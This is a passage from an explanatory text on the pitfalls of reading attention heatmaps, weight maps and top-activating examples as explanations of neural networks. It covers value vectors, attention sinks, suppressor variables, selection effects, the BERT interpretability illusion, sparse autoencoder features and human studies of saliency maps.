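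None of these experiments covered the many heads and layers of a transformer, so their numbers don't apply to the constructed head. A large weight in that head can still matter little for the same reasons, and transformers add further reasons.

### Why a large weight can matter little

A head mixes value vectors in proportion to their attention weights, so the contribution of a single word has the size

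attention weight × length of the value vector

and the heatmap shows only the first factor. The table returns to the row for "herself" in "Anna hurt herself" and adds made-up value vectors with two entries each.

| Word | Attention weight | Value vector | Weight times value | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.67 | (0.3, 0) | (0.20, 0) | 0.20 |
| hurt | 0.24 | (0, 3) | (0, 0.72) | 0.72 |
| herself | 0.09 | (1, 0) | (0.09, 0) | 0.09 |

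The brightest square is under "Anna", but "hurt" contributes more than three times as much to the head's output. Contributions can also cancel, so two words with equal weights and the value vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) add nothing in total, even if both squares are bright. The model then transforms the head's output with another table of parameters and adds the result, along with the other heads' outputs, to the vector the position already holds. A contribution that dominates one head's output may be small in that total.

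The label under a square can also mislead, because from the second layer on, the vector at a word's position is already a mixture. Suppose the first layer turns the vector at word A into 0.4 parts A and 0.6 parts B, and leaves the vector at word B unchanged. If a head in the second layer gives a weight of 0.9 to A's position and 0.1 to B's, its mixture contains 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 parts A and 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.64 parts B. The heatmap shows a weight of 0.9 on A, although nearly two thirds of the mixture comes from B. Attention rollout accounts for this mixing but leaves out the value vectors.

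Serrano and Smith saw the effect of mixing when they changed the encoder. With a recurrent encoder, a model's decision changed only after most of the attended items were removed. It changed much sooner when the encoder combined each word only with its two neighbours on either side, and sooner still when there was no encoder. Without an encoder, ranking by attention weight did about as well as ranking by gradient, or better. This fits the better agreement that Jain and Wallace found with their word-by-word encoder. The effect of mixing also fits a finding from translation research that attention weights sometimes pointed one word away from the expected one, since a recurrent encoder can move a word's information to its neighbour.

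Attention sinks have a different cause. A head's weights must sum to 1 even when there is nothing useful to gather, but the head can put most of that weight on a token with a very short value vector, which adds little to the output. If the first token has a weight of 0.95 and a value vector of length 0.02, its contribution has a length of 0.019. A word with a weight of 0.05 and a value vector of length 2 contributes 0.1, about five times as much, but is almost invisible next to the sink on the heatmap.

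The marker that separates passages in BERT and the few early tokens in the small transformer mentioned earlier behave like sinks. One can check for a sink by keeping the suspected position and replacing the rest of the text with something unrelated. If the column stays bright, the weight has little to do with the content. *ViRA* divides the attention on image patches by their attention under a generic request for the same purpose.

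Leaving sinks out of a heatmap and rescaling the remaining weights can make a head that mostly gathers nothing appear to have a clear preference. Suppose the constructed head gives 0.96 to the first token and 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 to the three nouns before a pronoun. Without the first token, the nouns' rescaled weights are 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. A caption can prevent this misreading by giving the total weight that the plotted words received before rescaling, which is 0.04 in this example.

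A sink can affect the output even if it carries no content. Suppose a token with a weight of 0.95 is blocked and the remaining weights, which total 0.05, are rescaled to sum to 1. Every other contribution becomes twenty times as large. The output may then change a great deal because the other tokens contribute more, not because the blocked token held any information.

### Sharp attention and correct answers

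People also use heatmaps to judge how reliable a model is. When a model answers a question about a dog, the answer seems more trustworthy if the model's attention lies in one compact spot on the dog than if it is scattered. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues tested this in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (May 2026), using three families of open models that take an image and a question and reply in text: LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and are small by current standards, with three to seven billion parameters.

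The researchers averaged the attention from the answer to the image patches over all heads in a layer. They measured the sharpness of the resulting map by its entropy and by its number of separate spots. For the second measure, they kept only the most attended part of the map, counted the connected groups of patches and subtracted one, so a single compact focus scores zero. They then correlated both measures with correctness (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one).

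Over 3,090 questions, the correlation was 0.001 for the number of spots (95% confidence interval −0.034 to 0.036) and −0.012 for entropy (95% confidence interval −0.047 to 0.024). Any overall linear relationship is therefore very weak.

An average over different kinds of question can hide opposite trends, and may do so here. In about 15% of a sample of LLaVA's wrong answers, attention formed one tight spot on the relevant object. In one case, the model was asked whether there was a chair, attended only to the chair, and answered "No". Attention was scattered in about 22% of correct answers, mostly on questions about the whole scene, such as whether it was a rainy day.

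But sharpness did no better when Mann and colleagues looked only at questions about whether a named object is in the picture. They used AUROC, the probability that a measure ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the attention measures scored between 0.501 and 0.505 on the three models.

These measures describe the shape of the attention but not where it lies. The researchers also trained a small network on LLaVA's full attention maps from all 32 layers, and it predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.725. The maps therefore contain information about correctness, but a viewer cannot pick it up by noticing a compact spot. A probe on the activations of LLaVA's best layer reached an AUROC of 0.956.

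Mann and colleagues also hid the 30% of patches that received the most attention. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma, and they gave no figure for Qwen2-VL. They concluded that attention is necessary for extracting features even though its sharpness doesn't predict success. They didn't test hiding the same number of patches at random, so some of the loss may come from hiding 30% of the picture, regardless of which patches were chosen. Even with that control, the experiment would show that the attended patches matter to the answer, not that the model interprets them correctly.

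*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, June 2026) reports the same two correlations and intervals, the same 3,090 questions and the same losses from hiding patches. Its nine authors include all seven from the May paper, and both papers link to the same code. It describes the same project, so it adds no independent support.

### Parameters without a fixed scale

A parameter map avoids some of these problems, because the plotted numbers are the same for every input. But a parameter multiplies an activation, so its size means little unless you know the typical size of that activation. If one activation is usually a hundred times as large as another, its parameter can be a hundredth the size and have the same effect.

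Researchers can change the colours of an attention head's heatmap without changing what the head does, because the attention weights depend only on the products of queries and keys. Doubling every parameter in the query table and halving every parameter in the key table leaves each product unchanged. Swapping the first two columns in each table also leaves the products unchanged, so a pattern that disappears after such a swap can't be a fact about what the head does.

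### How noise produces a large weight

Even when all inputs have the same scale, a large weight can belong to an input that carries no information about the concept. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed this for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Researchers in that field trained linear classifiers to tell two mental states apart and often took the largest weights to show where in the brain the difference lay.

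Their simplest example has two measurement channels:

x₁ = s + n
x₂ = n

Here s is the signal of interest, such as which of two tasks a person is doing, and n is a disturbance, such as the heartbeat. A linear classifier computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The best weights are (1, −1), which subtract the disturbance and recover the signal exactly, because (s + n) − n = s.

Four made-up measurements show why it needs both channels. The signal is 1 or −1, and the disturbance is 2 or −2.

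| s | n | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

The second channel is 2 half the time and −2 the other half, whatever the signal is, so it carries no information about the signal. The sign of the first channel matches the signal in only two of the four rows, while the difference between the channels matches it in all four. Yet a map of the weights shows two squares of equal strength, and a reader would conclude that both channels contain the signal.

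Haufe and colleagues derived a correction, which multiplies the weights by the covariance of the data and divides by the variance of the output:

a = Σw / var(output)

The table Σ holds the variance of each channel on its diagonal and the covariance between the channels elsewhere. If signal and noise are uncorrelated and have variances S and N, the first channel has variance S + N, the second has variance N, and their covariance is also N. Multiplying by the weights (1, −1) gives

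first entry: (S + N) × 1 + N × (−1) = S
second entry: N × 1 + N × (−1) = 0

The output is the signal, which has variance S, so dividing by S gives (1, 0). In the four measurements above, S is 1 and N is 4. The corrected numbers show that the signal is in the first channel only.

The weights describe how to combine the channels to obtain the output. The correction works because it reverses the direction, giving how much each channel rises on average when the output rises by 1. Haufe and colleagues call the corrected numbers an activation pattern. For one output, each number is the slope of an ordinary regression of a channel on that output.

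A channel without the signal can even get the larger weight. In another of their examples, the best classifier gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one because of how the noise in the two channels is correlated. The informative channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the correct label, the uninformative one 0.04, and the weighted combination 0.92. Weights can also be zero at channels that contain the signal.

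Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels in a square grid to see how much this matters with more channels. The signal made up 10% of the data, a second source that partly overlapped with it made up 60%, and noise made up the rest. The weights of three kinds of classifier correlated with the true location of the signal at 0.44 to 0.76 before correction and 0.96 to 0.99 after it.

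All three classifiers put large weights in one corner of the grid, where there was no signal. Those weights recurred across repetitions and would have passed a test of statistical significance. Stable bright squares in a parameter map are therefore not enough to show that those squares contain signal. Training methods that push small weights to zero made the map look tidier but did not remove the large weights in that corner.

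The derivation is exact only for a linear model. Each table of parameters inside a neural network is linear, and the activations it multiplies are usually correlated, so a network can learn the same kind of subtraction. The correction can then show which activations rise and fall with the number a unit computes, but not what later, non-linear steps do with that number. A linear probe is a linear classifier, so its weights need to be interpreted with the same care as those of the classifiers in Haufe and colleagues' paper.

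### When the false positives appear

Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, objected that these examples had weak signals and strong noise. They took recordings from 38 electrodes in the brain of one resting patient and divided them into trials of two invented conditions. They then added an artificial signal to chosen electrodes in the trials of one condition, so they knew which electrodes had it. They varied the signal's strength from 1 to 8 times the spread of the background activity, and the number of electrodes given the signal from 2 to 38.

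When the signal was strong, the false positives disappeared from the weight maps of both classifiers that Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda tested. Weak signals produced some, but an electrode without the signal seldom ranked among the ten with the largest weights. Testing each electrode separately also produced false positives, but it did so when the signal was strong. The researchers concluded that weights can sometimes serve as a proxy for the underlying signal, but that it is hard to tell whether this holds for a given dataset.

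The evidence comes from one patient and from signals that the researchers added without regard to how the noise was correlated. Theory also suggests that a strong signal is no general protection. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, studied two inputs with correlated noise, of which only the first contains the signal. For the best possible classifier, the weights have the ratio

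w₂ / w₁ = −c × s₁ / s₂

where c is the correlation between the two noises and s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations. With c = 0.8 and noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the ratio is about −1, so the uninformative input gets as much weight as the informative one.

The ratio in this formula doesn't depend on the strength of the signal. The false positives in the study of brain recordings probably disappeared instead because the classifiers could already separate the 116 trials by the strong signal and gained little from cancelling noise. If so, the result depends on the training method and the amount of data, and a researcher with another kind of model can't rely on it.

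### Whether a suppressor counts as important

Statisticians call an input like x₂ a suppressor variable. It has no relation to the answer by itself but improves the prediction by removing noise from another input. Wilming and colleagues calculated the scores that a range of explanation methods give their two inputs. The gradient gives the suppressor a nonzero score whenever the noises are correlated, because in a linear model the gradient is the weight. So do several other popular methods, including LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction, and SHAP, which divides the output among the inputs using a rule from game theory. The correction of Haufe and colleagues gives the suppressor a score of exactly zero.

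Methods that remove or scramble an input and measure the loss of accuracy also credit the suppressor. This is harder to call a mistake, because a classifier with weights (1, −1) does get worse without x₂, and an explanation that left x₂ out would misdescribe how the classifier produces its output. Wilming and colleagues count it as an error because they define an important input as one that has a statistical relation to the answer. Under the definition of faithfulness used for models, crediting x₂ is correct, and the only error is to conclude that an input contains the concept because the model relies on it.

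In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue that people make that step almost every time they use an explanation. They describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally changes with age, so a good model has to subtract the blood pressure that is normal for the patient's age. A doctor who sees a large weight on age may conclude that the disease affects older people more, or may distrust a model that is working properly. Lighting and weather can play the same role in photographs.

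The argument matters for discrimination audits. If a model gives a large weight to a protected attribute such as gender, it may be using the attribute against people, or it may be removing the attribute's influence from another input. In the two-channel example, let n stand for the attribute. With the weights (1, −1), the output is s and has no correlation with n. If an auditor sees the large weight on x₂ and has that input removed, the output becomes x₁ = s + n, and its correlation with n rises to 0.89 for the four measurements in the table.

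## How the choice of examples shapes the conclusion

Even when a plotted number measures what the caption claims, readers see only the heatmaps somebody chose to print. A model with 144 heads produces 144,000 heatmaps for a thousand sentences, and a paper has room for perhaps five.

### Where selection enters

In the constructed example, the researcher first chose which texts to look at. News reports contain different sentences from novels, and short sentences make tidier figures than long ones. The researcher then went through the layers and stopped at a head that looked interesting. Looking only at the last layer, as in the English–Tamil translation study, narrows the search from the start. Finally, the researcher picked five heatmaps for the paper and left the rest out.

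Researchers also choose which relation to report. A researcher who browses attention heads without a hypothesis may be as ready to report a head that links verbs to their objects as one that shows some other relation. Each additional relation that would have counted as a discovery makes it more likely that some head will appear to match one by chance.

The pool is often much larger than 144. Many researchers now study language models with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many units, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) reports that these networks typically have between 16,384 and 262,144 features, and that studies often inspect only about a hundred by hand. That is at most about 0.6% of the features, so how a study picks them matters a great deal.

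### The odds for the constructed head

Suppose that none of the 144 heads has anything to do with pronouns. In each sentence, each head puts its largest noun weight on one of the three nouns at random, independently of the other heads and sentences. The chance of hitting the right noun is then 1/3, and the chance that one particular head is right on five particular sentences is

(1/3)⁵ = 1/243 ≈ 0.4%

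This small number makes five correct heatmaps look convincing. But it applies only if the researcher fixed the head and the sentences before looking. If the researcher searched all 144 heads, the chance that at least one of them is right on all five sentences is

1 − (242/243)¹⁴⁴ ≈ 45%

Choosing the sentences helps even more. If the researcher looks at 20 sentences and may print the five best, a head only has to be right on five of the 20. A guessing head is right on 6.7 of them on average, and the chance of at least five is

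1 − Σ C(20, k) (1/3)ᵏ (2/3)²⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 85%

where the sum runs over k from 0 to 4, and C(20, k) is the number of ways to pick k sentences out of 20.

| What the researcher may choose | Chance that guessing supplies five correct heatmaps |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4% |
| The best of 144 heads | 45% |
| The five best of 20 sentences, for one fixed head | 85% |

If each head guesses independently among three options, about 122 of the 144 heads could supply a figure of five correct examples chosen from 20 sentences. If the five sentences are fixed but any of ten relations would have counted as a discovery, the chance that some head fits at least one relation in all five sentences is 99.7%.

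The 45% chance that at least one of the 144 heads gets all five sentences right by luck assumes that the heads choose at random and independently. In a real model, some heads behave alike, which leaves fewer than 144 separate chances and lowers the 45%. Others may follow a different rule, such as picking the subject. Using nine fixed sentences instead of five reduces the chance that any of 144 heads choosing at random gets them all right to 0.7%. But if the pronoun refers to the subject in every sentence, a head that picks the subject would pass nine as easily as five.

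### The illusion in BERT

The best-known experiment on choosing examples began as an attempt to find meaningful neurons. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences through BERT without further training. For each sentence, they took the final-layer vector at the marker that opens every input, a common way to represent a whole sentence. The vector has 768 entries, and they called each entry a neuron. To interpret a neuron, they read the ten sentences that gave it the highest values.

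The sentences came from four collections: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random part of Wikipedia, and online novels. Among the Quora questions, neuron 221 responded most strongly to those about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". Its top sentences from the question-answering passages reported events and began with a date, such as one about a football club's talks over a new stadium in 2006. In the novels, its top sentences described people taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone who used only one collection would have found a clear meaning for the neuron and had no reason to doubt it.

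To measure how common this is, the researchers read sets of ten sentences, with two people reading each set, and noted whether the sentences shared a pattern, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length. Each set held either the top ten sentences for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction (a mixture of all 768 entries in random proportions), or ten sentences drawn at random. They knew which collection a set came from but not which of the three kinds it was.

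| Kind of set | Sets | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 20 | 2 | 3 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 27 | 6 | 0 |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 4 | 11 | 14 |

Patterns were much more common in the top-activating sets than in random sets, so the annotators did not just imagine them. But random directions showed patterns as often as neurons did. Nobody trained BERT to give those directions a meaning, so a pattern among a neuron's top sentences is not evidence that the neuron is a special unit of meaning. Across the four collections, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

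The last row shows the risk of reading examples alone. In 19 of their 58 separate judgements of the random sets, about a third, the annotators found a pattern. When two people had to agree, the number of sets with a pattern was 4 out of 29.

Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion to three causes. The first is that the collections occupy different regions of the space of sentence vectors, so the top sentences for one neuron come from a different region in each collection. A simple classifier could identify the source collection of most sentences from their vectors. The second is that BERT places similar sentences close together within a region, so the ten sentences furthest in almost any direction are likely to be neighbours and share a topic. To support this, the researchers compared the distances among the top ten with the distances from each sentence to its nearest neighbours. The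 two overlapped more for sets in which the annotators had seen a pattern. The third cause is the annotators, who differed in how many patterns they reported, from an average of 0.56 per set to 1.6.

The most unusual 1% of the Quora questions also filled 48% of all places in the top tens, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appeared in the top ten of 56 neurons. The illusion still persisted when the researchers left out the most unusual 1% or even 10% of the questions.

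Some directions did have a stable meaning. The researchers divided the sentences into five groups by a neuron's value and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% by chance. The trend appeared in all four collections for 1.9% of the pairs, far more than chance would produce. The researchers argued that looking at the top ten sentences is a poor way to find such directions, because each sentence involves several concepts and the ten may happen to share one other than the concept the direction represents.

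The experiment covered one model, mostly its final layer, and the researchers checked two earlier layers only informally. They also did the annotation themselves, which could have biased it, but the blinding and the random sets reduce much of that risk.

### Whether newer models have the same problem

In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied neurons that help predict a particular next word, and the attention heads that activate those neurons, in two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia. They tried to avoid being misled by any one kind of text by drawing prompts from a mixed collection of code, books, academic writing and other text. One head was active before "as" in "as early as" but not in "such as". For each neuron, the 20 prompts that activated it most strongly came from at least two parts of the collection, usually three to five,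 so a pattern shared by those prompts was less likely to be a quirk of one source.

Neo and colleagues also had GPT-4 write an explanation of each head and use it to predict whether the head would be active on ten new prompts. The average score in the largest GPT-2 model they tested was 0.575, where guessing gives about 0.5. Some explanations allowed good predictions, but a typical one helped little. They acknowledged looking only at the prompts with the strongest responses.

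Top-activating examples also mislead because they show what a sparse autoencoder feature responds to but not the similar inputs that don't activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 text snippets that activated a feature, such as snippets about watermelons, and had it write ten similar ones. They counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. In a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, 1,347 of the features they tested had a high interpretability score. Of these, 82 were activated by half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 by a fifth or fewer.

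A lack of similarity doesn't seem to explain why the new texts failed to activate the features. The researchers had people compare texts with a feature's activating examples, without telling them where the texts came from. People judged 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of real activating texts. The problem affects only 6% of the high-scoring features, but the study had first excluded rare features and those that stopped responding when their examples were shortened, so the share may be different among the excluded features.

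A label can also be too broad from the start. *SAEExplainer*, a June 2026 paper on naming features, describes a feature that an existing catalogue had labelled as responding to third-person singular verbs. The paper found that it actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Every example of "Hates" in a title fits the broader label, so more top-activating examples of the same kind would not have exposed the mistake. It was exposed when texts written to match the label failed to activate the feature.

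The draw of examples can also affect which features look meaningful. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) studied a common procedure in which one language model describes a feature from examples and another scores the description by using it to predict when the feature responds. They repeated the procedure with new random draws from the same texts, on features from Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. For three of the four scores they tested, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as little as two random sets of ten would, or less. Rewording the descriptions while keeping the same examples changed the rankings far less.

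The average score over all features stayed fairly steady throughout, so a researcher who checked only the average would have missed the variation in individual features' scores. A paper that prints its "ten most interpretable features" may be showing ten that scored well by chance in one draw.

These results show that examples can still mislead in newer models, though in somewhat different ways. Neither Tian and colleagues nor van der Ben and colleagues used models larger than eight billion parameters or repeated the comparison between neurons and random directions, so we can't tell from their figures how often the illusion would appear in its original form in the largest models of 2026.

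### Why selection is hard to detect afterwards

An auditor who suspects that a company has cherry-picked its examples might hope to prove it by rerunning the analysis. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works for a different kind of explanation in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*. A counterfactual explanation states what change to an input would have changed the model's decision. In their invented example, a bank tells Alice that she would have got a loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work, but not that she would also have got it if she had identified as male.

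An explanation counts as cherry-picked if another available explanation ranks higher under the provider's own selection rule, such as "change as few features as possible". Proving this requires the full set of available explanations and the rule the provider actually used, but auditors see only what the provider discloses.

In one experiment, the auditor had the model, the code and the random settings. The provider claimed to choose the explanation with the fewest changes, but secretly avoided any that changed sex, relationship or marital status. The first ten explanations were all consistent with the claim, but eight of the first 100 were not. An auditor who checked ten of those 100 at random would miss all eight about 42% of the time.

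The auditor did better when the provider claimed to choose the explanation closest to the original input, because that rule produces fewer ties and leaves less room for a hidden preference. But a provider can choose the rule after seeing the results. In one example, a rejected applicant has five possible explanations. Counting changed features favours one that changes income and gender, while measuring distance on rescaled features favours one that changes income, employment and age. Both rules sound reasonable, so a provider that wants to hide gender can announce the second.

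Comparing average quality didn't help detect hidden sensitive features either. The researchers ran the method with many random settings, once with all features available and once with the sensitive ones excluded. In 25 of 100 pairs of runs, the version that excluded them changed fewer features on average, so it looked better by that measure. Detecting the exclusion is practically impossible for auditors who have only the explanations, without the model or method.

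The experiments used one dataset and mainly one type of model, and the size of the problem will vary. But researchers who use heatmaps have the same freedom to choose inputs, settings and the rule for a "representative" example. Rerunning the code for a published heatmap confirms that the model produces it, but does not reveal the heatmaps that the researcher left out. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend fixing the procedure beforehand, including the random seeds and how much computing the search may use.

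### One heatmap for nine kinds of defect

Showing more varied examples can expose a problem that a single good example hides. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, trained networks to sort maps of silicon wafers into nine classes. Each map marks the defective chips on a wafer. Eight classes are defect patterns, such as a ring, a scratch or a cluster in the centre, and the ninth is for maps with no pattern.

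They explained two of the networks with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to combine a network's last grid of features into a heatmap called a class activation map. For each class, they showed the wafer that one of these networks classified correctly with the most confidence. The colours of the heatmaps laid over these wafers seemed to change with the type of defect.

The raw heatmaps looked very different. One network's had nearly the same red blob in the upper left corner for all nine classes, and the apparent differences between classes came largely from the wafers showing through. The other network's mostly had a blob in one of the lower corners. Both networks reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) of about 90%.

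Measurements over many wafers agreed with the raw heatmaps. Jia and colleagues correlated each heatmap's ranking of the pixels with the locations of the defects, and the averages were 0.037 and 0.015. The correlation was 0.318 for a small vision transformer explained with attention rollout. This comparison tests whether a heatmap highlights the defects, not whether it highlights what the network used. Still, a heatmap that barely changes with the input can't explain why the network gave different answers.

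If the researchers had printed only one wafer, with a defect cluster in the upper left, the first network's heatmap would have looked excellent. The rule for choosing wafers also affected the impression. One close-up showed the first correctly classified wafer with a central defect, and its heatmap was almost uniformly dark instead of showing the blob. Both rules left out wafers that the network misclassified.

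A simple precaution is to print the heatmap without the underlying image, beside the average heatmap over many inputs. If the two look alike, the individual heatmap contains little information specific to that input.

### How well people read heatmaps

Careful selection helps only if viewers draw the right conclusions. People are good at seeing which part of an image a heatmap highlights. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) showed 200 people 31 heatmaps each, on photographs with at least two different objects, and asked which class the model was focusing on. One heatmap matched its object particularly well and served as an attention check, and 98% of participants chose the right class for it. That figure is an upper limit, not a typical score, because the heatmap was meant to be easy.

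Predicting what a model will do is much harder. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022) divided 180 people without a background in computer vision into nine groups. Everyone saw how a network classified photographs of birds. Five groups also saw heatmaps, made with a different method for each group, three saw other kinds of explanation, and one saw no explanation. The participants then predicted which images the network would classify correctly.

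None of the five heatmap groups did significantly better than the group without explanations. Two of the other methods did better than the heatmaps. One showed participants how much a named concept, such as stripes, mattered for the class, and the other showed them which changes to an image would make the network give a different answer. On a scale from 0 to 9, the heatmap groups rated the usefulness of their explanations between 1.5 and 2.1, and the other three groups between 6.1 and 7.4.

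The study had about 20 people per group, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Its title is also broader than its evidence, because the five methods were class activation maps and other saliency maps. Akula and Zhu call these "attention based", but none of them displayed a transformer's attention weights.

There is weak evidence that heatmaps help experts. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts working with a model that explained its answers through named concepts were 75% accurate without saliency maps and 81.7% accurate with them. The p-value was 0.09, so if the maps had no effect, a difference at least this large in their favour would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The researchers considered their sample too small to settle the question.

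Appearance has a clearer effect on trust. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), participants rated saliency maps from three versions of an image classifier. The first had ordinary training, the second had adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, and the third combined adversarial training with smoothing inside the network.

| Version | Rating for sufficiency | Rating for trust | Share who found it easiest to understand |
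|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarial training | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarial training and smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

Participants judged the maps by how plausible they looked, describing the ordinary ones as too noisy and praising the smoothed ones for matching the object better. But a network can rely on scattered pixels, and an accurate map of it would then look noisy and get a low rating. A researcher who picks the clearest heatmaps for a figure is therefore also picking the ones readers will trust most, whether or not they are faithful.

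### When a vision-language model does the inspecting

A vision-language model, like those that Mann and colleagues tested, can process every heatmap in a dataset, so researchers don't have to pick a few for people to read. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models*, using GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, two small models from 2024. Each model received a heatmap and the classifier's answer, and scored how well the highlighted region fitted the answer from 0 to 5. The researchers scored the same 200 images themselves.

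The heatmaps appeared both as the usual coloured overlays and as masked photographs in which everything outside the highlighted region was black.

| Inspecting model | Presentation | Correlation with people's scores | Share of its explanations that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Masked photograph | 0.54 | 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Coloured overlay | 0.53 | 76% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Masked photograph | 0.50 | 79% |
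| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Coloured overlay | 0.41 | 54% |

The human scorers' ratings correlated with one another at 0.71. The overlay probably did worse because its colours cover details of the object. With a different masking threshold, Gemini's correlation rose to 0.64, but the researchers compared the thresholds on the same 200 images, so part of that gain may be luck.

They also tested whether the procedure could find a planted flaw. They trained 31 classifiers to tell cats from dogs, some of them on data in which every cat picture had a red dot in the corner. For each classifier, they counted how many of 20 images the classifier got wrong or the inspecting model gave a low score. The correlation between this count and whether the training data had the red dots was 0.70 in absolute value. That is promising, but the count mixes the classifier's errors with the inspecting model's scores, so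 it doesn't show how much the inspecting model contributed.

Automation removes one source of selection but does not solve the problem of plausibility. Nguyen and colleagues prompted the models to judge whether the highlighted region contained evidence for the answer, and a model can output "yes" for a region that the classifier ignored. Newer vision-language models may agree more closely with people, but people's judgements of heatmaps have the same weakness.

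In work on text, language models often both write the descriptions of features and score them. Kim and colleagues warn that the two steps can then share the same errors. Their system compares descriptions from three different procedures and sends selected cases to a person, who decides whether the feature or the description is at fault. They acknowledge that agreement between the procedures is only a proxy for accuracy, because the models behind them may share biases.

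### Rules for choosing examples

Drawing examples at random is the simplest protection against selective choice. The researcher defines which inputs qualify, such as sentences with three nouns before a pronoun, and lets a program pick the ones to print. Bahdanau and colleagues did this for three of their four translation grids in 2014. Some of the examples will be long, dull or hard to read, and a few random examples can't replace a score on a separate test set. A head that is right 60% of the time will be right on all five random sentences in 8% of draws, and a researcher who keeps drawing until that happens is choosing the examples again. Researchers should therefore fix the random seed in advance.

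A purely random sample may contain no responses from a unit that rarely responds, so it is better to sample from the whole range of responses. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026), a study of GPT-2, used up to ten top-activating examples per feature and five from each quarter of the range of nonzero responses. That is up to 30 examples to write each description, or 6,000 for the 200 features it studied in each sparse autoencoder. Few people would read that many, and the study used language models instead. It then tested the descriptions on separate articles, with up to 50 examples on which the feature responded and 50 random ones on which it did not.

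Weak responses are also harder to interpret. *Scaling Monosemanticity* examined Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Another model graded how well about 1,000 responses per feature, at all strengths, fit the feature's label. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks, so a reader who saw only the top examples would think the feature was narrower than it is. According to the paper, the very weakest responses don't mean much, so a loose fit there need not count against a label.

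Combining top-activating examples with random ones leaves out the middle of the range. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) found that a correlation computed on such a mixture failed a basic check of whether a score gets worse when the description is too broad. Such a score could miss an overly broad label like "third-person singular verbs".

Printing failures beside successes shows readers where a pattern stops holding. For the constructed head, the failures are sentences in which the largest noun weight falls on the wrong noun. Finding them requires someone to label the right noun in every sentence, and including them will make the figure look less impressive. The caption should also give the overall success rate, because a figure with three successes and three failures would otherwise suggest that the head is right half the time.

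A second dataset guards against the kind of illusion Bolukbasi and colleagues found, if it differs enough from the first. *NeuronScope* (2026), for example, collects examples for each neuron from both chatbot conversations and web pages, and allows for several meanings per neuron. But the researcher has to label the new data, and some units may respond to too little of it. In the experiments by van der Ben and colleagues, 258 features of Pythia-160M had at least one example in a broad text collection, but only 215 had one in Wikipedia. When the datasets disagree, an interpretation may still hold for one of them. If a head seems to link pronouns to nouns in news reports but not in novels, it may still do so in news reports, and the caption should then limit the claim to news reports.

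Researchers can state their selection procedure in a few lines. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest reporting the text collection, the number of examples and how they were picked (such as "top 10 from a pool of 100"), the number of random draws, the model that wrote the descriptions, and a measure of how stable the results are. Researchers who do this give up the freedom to change the rule after seeing the results, but readers still have to trust that the account is complete unless the procedure was published beforehand. Once the caption for the constructed head gives the numbers of heads and sentences searched, readers can work out how easily guessing would have produced the same figure.

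## Counting the pattern on inputs not used to find it

Five heatmaps are too few to tell whether a head is usually right or was lucky five times, so the researcher tests it on a few hundred new sentences. This involves defining a hit, drawing a test set, computing the share of hits with its margin of error, and comparing that share with chance and with the best rival rule. The comparison with the rival rule is often the most informative step, and it uses only the sentences in which the concept and the rival rule point to different nouns.

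### Defining a hit

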